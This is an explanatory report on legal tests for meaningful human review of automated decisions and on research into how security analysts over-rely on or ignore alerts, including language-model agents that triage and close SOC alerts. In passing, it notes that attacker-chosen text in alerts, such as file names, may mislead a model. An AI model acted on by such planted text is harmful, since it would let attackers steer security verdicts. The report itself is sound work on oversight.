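The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and its section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can also make regulations that settle particular kinds of case.

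The new British rules are more permissive than the European ones. An organisation can make most significant decisions automatically if it informs the people affected, lets them object, and has a human intervene when they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A bank may therefore let software lock an account before anyone reviews the alert, as long as the customer can have a person look at it afterwards.

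Police forces have similar rules for decisions that harm someone. They may omit these safeguards for reasons such as public security if they soon reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reviewer who sees a score and clicks "approve" would meet this test, as would one who never used the opportunity.

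*Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's local-government technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises public bodies that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". "Timely" suggests that the review should come early enough to matter, which is slightly different from giving the reviewer enough time.

An organisation still has other duties when a person makes the decision. The ICO's guidance *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?*, which the regulator is revising because of the new Act, says organisations still need a lawful basis for using personal data.

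The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology define human involvement more exactly. They cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output and use it in the decision, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

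The regulations apply to businesses covered by California's privacy law. Those already using such technology for significant decisions, which concern finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business that dismissed staff because of insider-threat alerts, without real review, would have to comply, but one that automatically isolated their laptops generally would not. The regulations don't apply to a public school district with gun-detection cameras, because it isn't a business.

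In Europe, Britain and California, the special rules for automated decisions do not apply when a person genuinely reviews the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to overstate human involvement.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as "high-risk", and adding a reviewer does not remove a system from that class.

Article 14 applies to the design of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. The maker must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.

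Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The organisation must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which could help an investigator check what information a reviewer had.

These articles make oversight possible, but they generally don't require a person to examine each output before anyone acts on it. A supervisor with a stop button might be enough for some systems. Neither article sets a minimum review time, though "necessary support" could arguably include enough staff to review outputs properly.

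A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which is software that identifies people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces on security cameras with a database of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. According to the explanatory text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, this is because of the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

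A second reviewer adds more when the two checks are independent. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 400. But if they compare the same two blurred photographs, both could wrongly confirm close to one in 20. The requirement to check "separately" should at least prevent the second person from just signing below the first.

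EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. Even then, police who search recorded footage for a suspect may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the software's match.

The table compares the tests with the four conditions for analysis:

| Text | Status | Understanding | Other evidence | Time | Power to change the outcome |
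|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Advice | Competence | All relevant data | Not stated | Yes |
| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, general rule | Binding | Only "meaningful" | Only "meaningful" | Only "meaningful" | Only "meaningful" |
| LOTI and Shoosmiths | Advice | "Competent" | Not stated | "Timely" | Not stated |
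| California's regulations | Binding, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

California's definition comes closest to specifying what counts as analysing an alert. None of the binding texts specifies how long the reviewer should have, although a British court could decide that a ten-second glance was not "meaningful".

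### Which security tools are high-risk

A system's class depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) explain them with examples. The draft is advice on interpreting the Act, and the final version may differ.

According to the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", except that it may help show that a system only does a narrow or preparatory task. The European Commission gives the example of software that labels job applicants "high risk" after a background check. The software itself is still classed as high-risk even though "human review is formally part of the process", because in practice the label heavily influences who advances. The court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA.

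Many network-defence tools fall outside the high-risk class because of how the Act treats critical infrastructure. Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component protects against physical harm or damage, and the Act excludes components meant only for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Under the draft, the user must also be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

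According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, software that monitors an electricity company's network traffic and alerts its security staff is not high-risk, but cameras and radar that protect the perimeter of the same site are. The exclusion doesn't depend on how much the software does by itself, since it also covers an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers, which identifies and neutralises threats in real time. But the network monitor operates separately from the machines that control the grid, and a tool that could cut off one of those machines would fit the exclusion less well.

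Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The difference seems to be the operator's check, which should hardly matter according to the guidelines.

The cybersecurity exclusion also has a limit. AI can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU safety laws regulate. Under the draft guidance on this rule, cybersecurity AI may be in scope, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive (2026). Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated cybersecurity AI in wireless equipment the same way. A router maker therefore can't assume that the exclusion for infrastructure covers the AI protection built into its routers.

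Annex III, which covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers' behaviour, may or may not apply to software that monitors employees. The draft guidelines give employee risk profiling as an example of what is covered, but exclude systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets. A tool that flags unusual downloads to the SOC might qualify for this exclusion, but probably not if managers also used its risk scores in performance reviews.

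For cameras, it matters most whether the software identifies anyone. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page treats software that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera as high-risk. Face recognition at a stadium entrance is not "remote", because visitors step in front of the camera to get in. Tracking a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline is not remote biometric identification either, because it uses no biometric features.

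The page doesn't mention gun detection in schools. A detector that recognises only objects doesn't identify people, so it probably isn't biometric identification. The Act's entry on student behaviour concerns cheating in tests. If the software sent police to the school by itself, Annex III's entry on AI for dispatching emergency services might apply. Baltimore County's system is outside the EU, so these rules would not have protected the students at Kenwood.

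### When the high-risk duties begin

The EU has delayed these duties. For the uses in Annex III, the law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. The 2030 deadline matters mainly for systems already on the market before the duties begin.

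Until then, a European company with a high-risk security system can prepare to meet Articles 14 and 26, but the GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply to it.

### What cyber agencies advise

Most network-defence tools fall outside the high-risk class, so a SOC gets more direct help from the advice of national cyber agencies, which is usually not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms treats automated response as supporting human incident responders, not replacing them.

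In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies ask operators to train staff in the risks of AI, keep people involved in decisions that affect safety, and plan for AI failures in their incident response. For a water company, this could mean having an engineer check a pressure gauge at the pump before accepting an AI system's warning. The gauge gives her evidence from outside the AI system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such evidence.

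## Over-reliance, alert fatigue and the quality of review

A reviewer can have the training, evidence, time and authority to analyse an alert and still not do it. An engineer who could check the pressure gauge at the pump, for example, may accept the AI system's warning without looking. This can happen because the software is nearly always right or because it is nearly always wrong. A remedy for one of these problems can make the other worse.

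### How review fails with a reviewer present

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | The reviewer follows a wrong output | An AI tool calls the malicious invoice harmless, and the analyst closes the alert |
| Error of omission | The reviewer misses something the system did not report | The tool mentions one infected laptop, and she does not look for a second |
| Complacency | The reviewer checks less because the system has usually been right | After 300 correct verdicts, she stops opening the logs |
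| Alert fatigue | The reviewer responds more weakly or slowly after many false alarms | After a morning of false PowerShell alerts, she gives the next one ten seconds |
| Prevalence effect | The reviewer misses real threats because they are rare | She reads the logs but passes over a strange address, having seen no real attack for months |
| Disuse | The reviewer ignores or rejects correct outputs | The tool correctly reports an attack, and she dismisses it because the tool was wrong last week |

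Automation bias covers errors of commission and omission. Closing an alert because the AI tool wrongly advised it is an error of commission, even though the SOC misses an attack as a result. Researchers found both kinds of error in aviation and other monitoring work with older automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

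Complacency is hard to notice while the tool's verdicts are correct. An analyst who approves 300 correct verdicts without opening a log gets the same results as one who checks all 300, so the SOC discovers the complacency only when the tool makes a mistake.

Alert fatigue and the prevalence effect usually occur together, because a queue full of harmless alerts has few real ones in it. But fatigue depends on how many harmless alerts an analyst has handled. The prevalence effect depends on how rare the real ones are, so it can affect a rested analyst with a short queue.

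*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models treat the findings of other security software, notes in its summary of the human research that false alarms often cause disuse. A reviewer who overrides correct outputs can make a good system worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reports meta-analytic evidence that people working with AI on judgement tasks tend to do worse than the AI alone. This pattern is drawn from many kinds of task and may not hold for a particular SOC, so a SOC should measure whether its analysts improve on its tool's accuracy before assuming that they do.

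### An experiment on false alarms

Axelsson and others argued that false alarms make analysts perform worse. Layman and Roden tested this claim in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), with 52 volunteers recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses.

Each volunteer played a junior analyst and had to escalate or dismiss 50 simulated alerts. All the alerts were for "impossible travel", where the same user logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Harmless explanations included a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. A playbook explained how to tell harmless logins from suspicious ones.

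Half of the alerts shown to one group were false, compared with 86% for the other group. The researchers didn't tell participants the false alert rate or whether their answers were right. They excluded one participant who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real alerts among the 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
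| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions overall (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the real alerts they caught. The second group took significantly longer, by about 40%, and far more of its escalations were false.

Most of the drop in precision from 80% to 33% follows from the mix of alerts rather than from worse judgement. The first group escalated roughly 21 of its 25 real alerts and five of its 25 false ones. At the same rates, an analyst given seven real alerts and 43 false ones would escalate about six real and nine false, for a precision of 40%. The two groups also made about the same share of correct decisions. Layman and Roden conclude that a false-alarm rate of 50% would make analysts significantly more accurate, but their figures support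 only the claim that it would make them faster and waste less of the senior analysts' time.

The second group may have spent the extra time checking alerts that the first group felt they could trust. It also had fewer real attacks to learn from. One of its members reported escalating many more alerts than seemed necessary "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in detection. With only seven real alerts, missing one lowers a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points, and the second group's mean rate was lower, at 69% against 78%. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, so it couldn't measure the effect of months of false alarms. Most of the volunteers were not professionals, although many tier 1 analysts aren't very experienced either.

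Layman and Roden review older experiments in which people responded more slowly to unreliable alarms because they stopped to verify them. When the system gave people too little information to verify an alarm, they tended to respond to every alarm or to none, which saved time.

### When real attacks are rare

Even in the group with 86% false alarms, one alert in seven was real, a far higher proportion than in most SOCs. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested attack rates as low as 1%. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails (60, 15 or three).

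Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount, whether from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Layman and Roden suggest that they may have found no significant loss of detection because it only appears when real threats are very rare. In the worked example, 1.8% of the SOC's alerts are real, which is close to the 1% rate at which attacks succeeded most often.

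Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that blocks most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. The filter can still be worth having. Suppose it cuts the number of attacks from 60 to three but raises the share that people miss from 10% to 40%. About one attack then succeeds instead of six. But if the organisation assumed that people still missed only 10%, four times as many attacks would get through as it expected.

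The same effect probably applies to a reviewer looking for an AI tool's mistakes. If the tool is wrong once in 100 verdicts, its errors are as rare as the rarest attacks in the email experiment.

### Watching for 90 minutes

The rarity of targets also matters in camera surveillance, as does time spent watching. Most vigilance research has found that performance declines after 20 to 35 minutes, but much of it used simple signals in a laboratory. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and report four kinds of behaviour.

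On average, the 42 operators did not get worse over time, but the 29 who specialised in surveillance performed differently from the 13 generalists. The researchers added 31 novices and compared all three groups. The novices and generalists got worse, while the specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

The participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* (Donald, 2011), a doctoral thesis on the same people, reports that every target was visible on screen. The participants' attention also lapsed and recovered at different times, so a compulsory break after 30 minutes would come too late for some and interrupt others who were doing well.

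These operators searched continuous video without any AI alerts. The study therefore shows how little a school can rely on people to find guns that the software misses, but it doesn't measure how well someone judges a single image that software has picked out. In Baltimore County, nobody could watch more than 7,000 cameras closely, and reviewers mostly see what the detector reports. This arrangement therefore leads to errors of omission, in which reviewers miss a gun because the detector didn't report it.

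### Do trained analysts follow wrong advice?

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from studies of people who had little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four studies that found none.

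This is mildly reassuring for a SOC with senior analysts, but less so for one with student interns. A short experiment may also miss complacency, which can take months to develop even in an expert.

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to deliberately give reviewers some wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this in an experiment with US military cadets and members of the public. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They decided before and again after receiving accurate or inaccurate advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has relied on the advice too much, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice has relied on it too little.

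*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a comparison of four styles of explanation in alert triage. One of its measures is how often participants reversed their first judgement after reading the explanation. This measure is less informative without the correct answers for comparison, because a reversal could correct a mistake or introduce one.

There is still little good evidence about analysts who receive wrong AI advice under working conditions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues, who interviewed SOC staff about language models, propose gathering such evidence with an experiment that compares junior and senior analysts under time pressure while varying the model's advice.

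### What 25 practitioners said

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, in interviews averaging 79 minutes. The group included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All 25 had used language models.

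The researchers asked each participant to rate five risks: hallucinations (invented or false output), bias, model drift (performance that worsens over time), data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews. Participants worried most that a model would miss an attack and the analyst would accept its answer. One security chief described the change as going from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks."

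Most attributed over-reliance to people more than to the technology, and the researchers grouped their explanations into seven human causes:

| Cause | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust automated suggestions more than senior staff do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting outputs uncritically |
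| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less mental energy for critical checking |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less personally accountable when an AI system shares the decision |

A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. One SOC manager described how people might stop reviewing it without ever deciding to. They use the tool in daily life, it works, and "at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier". Then they skip it again, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions.

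Participants recommended safeguards far more often than they used them. Nearly all suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Several proposed training a model further on their own data, but nobody had done so. Almost all agreed that hosting a model privately would prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOCs. Most did describe human checking as standing practice, though some admitted to skipping it.

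Most participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people, since a missed attack is worse than a wasted investigation. That makes sense for any single alert, but thousands of extra alerts would worsen the time pressure and fatigue that the same participants blamed for over-reliance. Some also believed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought junior staff benefit most from using the models.

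One engineer argued that over-reliance would not matter if models became good enough never to make errors. A model that rarely makes errors is more realistic, and it could still reduce the number of wrong verdicts, even with less careful reviewers. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of the final verdicts are wrong. If the model's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers become so complacent that they catch only 20% of its errors, 0.8% are wrong. The SOC would make fewer errors overall, but its reviewers would be less likely to stop an attacker who had worked out how to mislead the model.

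Thurner and colleagues asked analysts for their perceptions and did not measure how often they followed a wrong output, so the high rating doesn't show that over-reliance is the most common or most damaging problem. They also chose the five risks themselves and left out deliberate attacks on the model, which many participants raised unprompted. Most participants worked in Western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer. Some participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check outputs.

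### Showing how reliable the system is

A calibrated score matches how often the system is right, so it should help reviewers decide when to trust the system. In experiments that Layman and Roden review, people who learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms.

Responding to the same proportion of alarms as are real is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If 75 of 100 alarms are real, someone who responds to 75 at random will deal with about 56 real threats and miss about 19. Responding to all 100 would miss none and waste 25 responses. A reviewer therefore needs both the probability that an alarm is real and a rule for what to do at each probability.

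Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, base such a rule on the cost of each mistake. An alert with probability p of being an attack is worth escalating when the expected cost of closing it is at least as high as the expected cost of a needless investigation:

p × cost of a missed attack ≥ (1 − p) × cost of a needless investigation

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

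p ≥ cost of a needless investigation ÷ (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who waits for 70% confidence would close many alerts worth investigating. In the worked example, where precision is 1.8%, investigating an alert is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs at least 56 times as much as a needless investigation, which it easily could.

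Chowdhury and Tanvir report that their approach greatly reduced costs, but they tested it on simulated analysts rather than people. Each simulated analyst escalated alerts above a fixed probability, set at 70% for someone misled by uncalibrated scores and 9% for someone using their display. A 9% threshold will nearly always catch more attacks than a 70% one, so the result mostly reflects these assumptions. They also add a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability near 50%, but this has no effect at the 9% threshold because those alerts are already escalated.

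To test how a score display affects people, a trial would have to change only the display. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial in which 167 security analysts each triaged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts, a short rationale and information about its accuracy, in a queue sorted by those verdicts. Another 59 saw the emails in the same order but without any sign of the AI, and 52 saw them in random order. This design separates the effect of the order from the effect of seeing the AI's output. It can't isolate the effect of the accuracy information, because the analysts who received it also saw the verdicts and rationales.

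### Asking for a judgement first

A reviewer who has already seen the software's verdict, such as "benign, 96%", will find it hard to assess the logs independently. An organisation can have reviewers record their own verdict before the software shows its answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research on AI-assisted decisions that found this reduces over-reliance, though that research was not specific to SOC analysts.

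An analyst who investigates every alert from scratch saves little time by using the AI tool. A SOC could instead hide the tool's answer until the analyst has reached a verdict, but only for one in 20 alerts, chosen at random, and for every proposal to shut down an important system. The SOC could also use the random sample to measure how often analysts abandon a correct verdict after seeing a wrong one from the tool.

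When analysts must judge an alert before seeing the tool's answer, an analyst in a hurry can defeat the purpose by entering a guess and then copying the tool's answer. Requiring her to name the log entry that supports her verdict would make this harder. Judging first also does not help with an attack that raised no alert.

### Explanations that people can check

Many participants in Thurner and colleagues' interviews wanted language models to give reasons and sources. One engineer objected that a model's reasoning can be persuasive even when its verdict is wrong, so an explanation may increase trust in a bad verdict. An analyst added that the sources models cite are not always reliable.

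*Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "The activity is consistent with routine administration" may sound sensible, but it gives an analyst nothing to check. If the tool links to the logs, an analyst can confirm in a few seconds that "The accounts spreadsheet started PowerShell at 09:00, as on the previous 30 working days".

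A tool's explanation may be true but incomplete, such as when it correctly reports that a spreadsheet ran at nine as usual but omits that another program on the same laptop contacted a server run by criminals. Links to evidence therefore help with errors of commission more than with errors of omission, unless the tool also lists which logs it didn't search.

### A second reviewer

In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, several practitioners proposed the four-eyes principle, under which two people must agree before an action goes ahead. One described it as the rule for releasing a new playbook. The researchers did not test whether the principle reduces triage errors.

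The effect of requiring two reviewers to agree depends on which decision they must agree on. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly close 10% of real attacks, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must agree to close an alert, they will close only 1% of real attacks. If both must agree to escalate, one reviewer's mistake is enough to close the alert, and they will miss 19%. A school that worries about an armed response to a harmless student might want two people to confirm a gun before it calls the police, but this increases the risk of dismissing a real gun.

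When two people review an alert, the second should form her own view before reading the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's summary, so that their mistakes are as independent as possible. Reviewing every alert twice would double the workload of a SOC that probably can't examine all its alerts once, so most SOCs would have to limit second reviews to a sample of closed alerts and to responses that are hard to reverse.

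Some practitioners suggested using a second language model as the checker. It costs less than a person and doesn't get tired, but two models with similar training, reading the same incomplete logs, may make the same mistake.

### Planted test alerts

Airport baggage screening addresses the problem of rare targets with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to report the weapon without knowing whether it is real. In *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, Wang, Megherbi and Breckon describe the technique as highly effective at improving screeners' vigilance and detection, but they say this as background to a technical proposal and do not test the claim.

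Donald tried something similar with the CCTV operators and novices. One group watched the video unaltered, another saw generic images inserted into it, and a third saw inserted images related to the behaviours they were looking for. The images seemed to make people more alert but did not significantly improve their detection of real targets. Knives look much alike in X-rays, whereas theft on a factory floor can take many forms, so practice with one example of theft may not help much with detecting another.

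There is some evidence that practice on frequent attacks helps analysts. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden summarise, one group trained on sets in which 52% of the alerts were real and another on sets with 12%. When both groups then judged alerts of which 32% were real, the group that had trained on more attacks detected more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms.

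In a busy SOC, planted alerts would do more to measure analysts' performance than to reduce the prevalence effect. Adding ten a day to the worked example would raise the share of alerts that are attacks from 1.8% to 2.7%, so attacks would still be rare. But after 20 working days the SOC would have 200 results with known answers. If analysts caught 160, it could estimate their detection rate at 80%. Closed tickets can't provide this figure because nobody knows how many were mistakes. At ten minutes each, the tests would take 100 minutes of analysts' time a day. They would also need to resemble current attacks, or analysts would learn to recognise the tests.

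A school faces a different danger, because a test alert that a reviewer confirms must never reach the police. At Kenwood, a real alert was still passed on after reviewers had cancelled it. The software would have to stop every test from going beyond the reviewer's screen and tell her it was a test immediately after her decision. She should also never have to guess whether an image is a test, since a reviewer who expects tests might hesitate over a real gun.

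### Fewer alerts

Cutting false alarms addresses alert fatigue directly and can also help with the prevalence effect. If the SOC in the worked example removed half of its 1,000 false alerts and kept all 18 real ones, triage would take about 86 hours a day instead of 170, and the share of real alerts would almost double to 3.5%. Layman and Roden's results suggest that analysts would also decide on each alert faster, though the false-alarm rates of their groups differed much more than in this example.

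A poor filter can produce the same reduction in workload. If it removed half of the real alerts along with half of the false ones, attacks would be exactly as rare in the queue as before, and analysts could not tell from the queue that nine attack alerts a day had disappeared. To find out, the SOC would have to review a sample of the removed alerts carefully enough to recognise an attack among alerts that are even more likely to be harmless than the ones the filter kept.

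## What happens when AI systems triage and close alerts

A filter that removes alerts from the queue has to judge them first, and language models can do much more of that judging than older filters could. SOCs use them in three arrangements, which differ in how much a person still sees:

- Evidence gathering: the AI system collects information about an alert, and an analyst reaches the verdict. For the invoice, it might fetch a list of the programs that PowerShell started, the age of the address it contacted and the name of the laptop's owner.
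- Recommended verdict: the system also proposes an answer, such as "attack, isolate the laptop", and an analyst confirms or changes it.
- Automatic closure: the system dismisses alerts that it judges harmless, and nobody sees them unless somebody goes looking.

When an AI system gathers evidence or recommends a verdict, an analyst has a chance to notice its mistakes. Automatic closure removes that chance unless somebody re-examines the closed alerts. The same software can often do all three, so a SOC may move from recommended verdicts to automatic closure by changing one setting.

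### One investigation, step by step

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a language-model agent and published its prompts and queries in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. The alert it investigates concerns a web server and contains only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The agent has logs from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it.

1. A fixed query counts the events in the network monitor's log and lists the most common alerts and addresses.
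2. A language model reads the alert and these counts and plans the investigation. It picks up to four ready-made queries, such as which addresses set off the most alerts, and can write one of its own. It must also choose words to search for in the login records, such as "failure".
3. Ordinary software checks the queries and runs them. It rejects any query that could change data, and returns at most five rows for each.
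4. A second call to the model summarises the results. In one run, it reported 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from one address.
5. A third call reads the summary and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round of queries. In the same run, it chose "malicious" with a confidence of 0.9 and recommended resetting daryl's password.

The third call receives only the summary, so it can't recover anything the summary left out. The failed logins also came from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. An analyst would want to know why, because the intruder might already have been on the server, in which case changing daryl's password wouldn't remove the intruder.

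Researchers ran an agent 100 times with each of four small models on logs from a real attack exercise, and 100 times on harmless logs from the same server. Some verdicts were "uncertain".

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Harmless logs called benign | Harmless logs called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 0% |
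| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 1% |

When the models received only the alert and the opening counts, they never called the attack malicious in 400 attempts. Their success at identifying it therefore depended mostly on the evidence they gathered. GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it called all the harmless logs uncertain, so an analyst would still have had to examine every alert.

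All of these runs used one attack and one invented alert. They measure how consistently each model handles that case, but give little evidence of how often it would be right about other attacks. Larger models may do better. Real alerts also contain text that an attacker can choose, such as file names, which may mislead a model.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues built an agent called the Companion for an American university SOC, where it worked on real tickets. The study, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, involved 14 months of fieldwork, but analysts other than the researchers used the agent only in the last four months. Six experienced analysts ran 108 tickets through it, and three of them ran 100 of those.

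The analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed a report without one. The Companion was set up to recommend verdicts, but on about a third of the tickets the analysts used it mainly to gather evidence.

Many of the changed verdicts came from alerts about traffic to Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Criminals use these tunnels, so the Companion often marked the alerts as uncertain. The analysts knew that students at the university also set them up, and closed 15 such alerts as benign. None of the Companion's tools could show how common the tunnels were on that network.

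In the Companion's first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through it, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and use rose quickly. Because the model produced only text, it could have invented a sentence about what a threat-intelligence service reported, but not a screenshot. However, a screenshot doesn't show whether the Companion looked in the right places.

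The analysts did catch some errors. In one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. In another, the alert cited a malware sample as background reading, and the Companion treated it as if it had been on the user's computer.

In all seven cases where the verdicts contradicted each other, the Companion had chosen "malicious" and the analyst chose "benign". The paper's counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert benign. Any attacks the Companion missed are most likely to be among those 38. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the Companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have accepted a mistake.

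### Why reuse and speed don't measure correctness

A high reuse rate shows that analysts found the drafts acceptable, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the analysts checked them poorly. The university's analysts did some checking, since they changed a third of the verdicts.

Speed is a similarly flawed measure, because closing an alert unread is the fastest way to handle it. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time on a ticket. Their median times with it were 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. Nobody had timed their manual work, so the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates. The slowest of the three had estimated that manual work took eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the measured time doesn't clearly show a saving. The analysts also chose which tickets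 to give the Companion, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

One analyst reported using the time saved to go into tickets in more depth. The same analyst later told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". Practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' interviews worried about this kind of dependence.

A larger field study, by Singh and colleagues, looked at what analysts ask a language model when they can ask anything. Ndichu and colleagues report that it collected 3,090 queries to GPT-4 from 45 analysts at one organisation over ten months. Analysts averaged about seven queries a month each, although some used the model much more than others. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. Analysts mostly used the model to make sense of unfamiliar material and kept the important decisions for themselves.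 These query counts don't show how often the answers were right.

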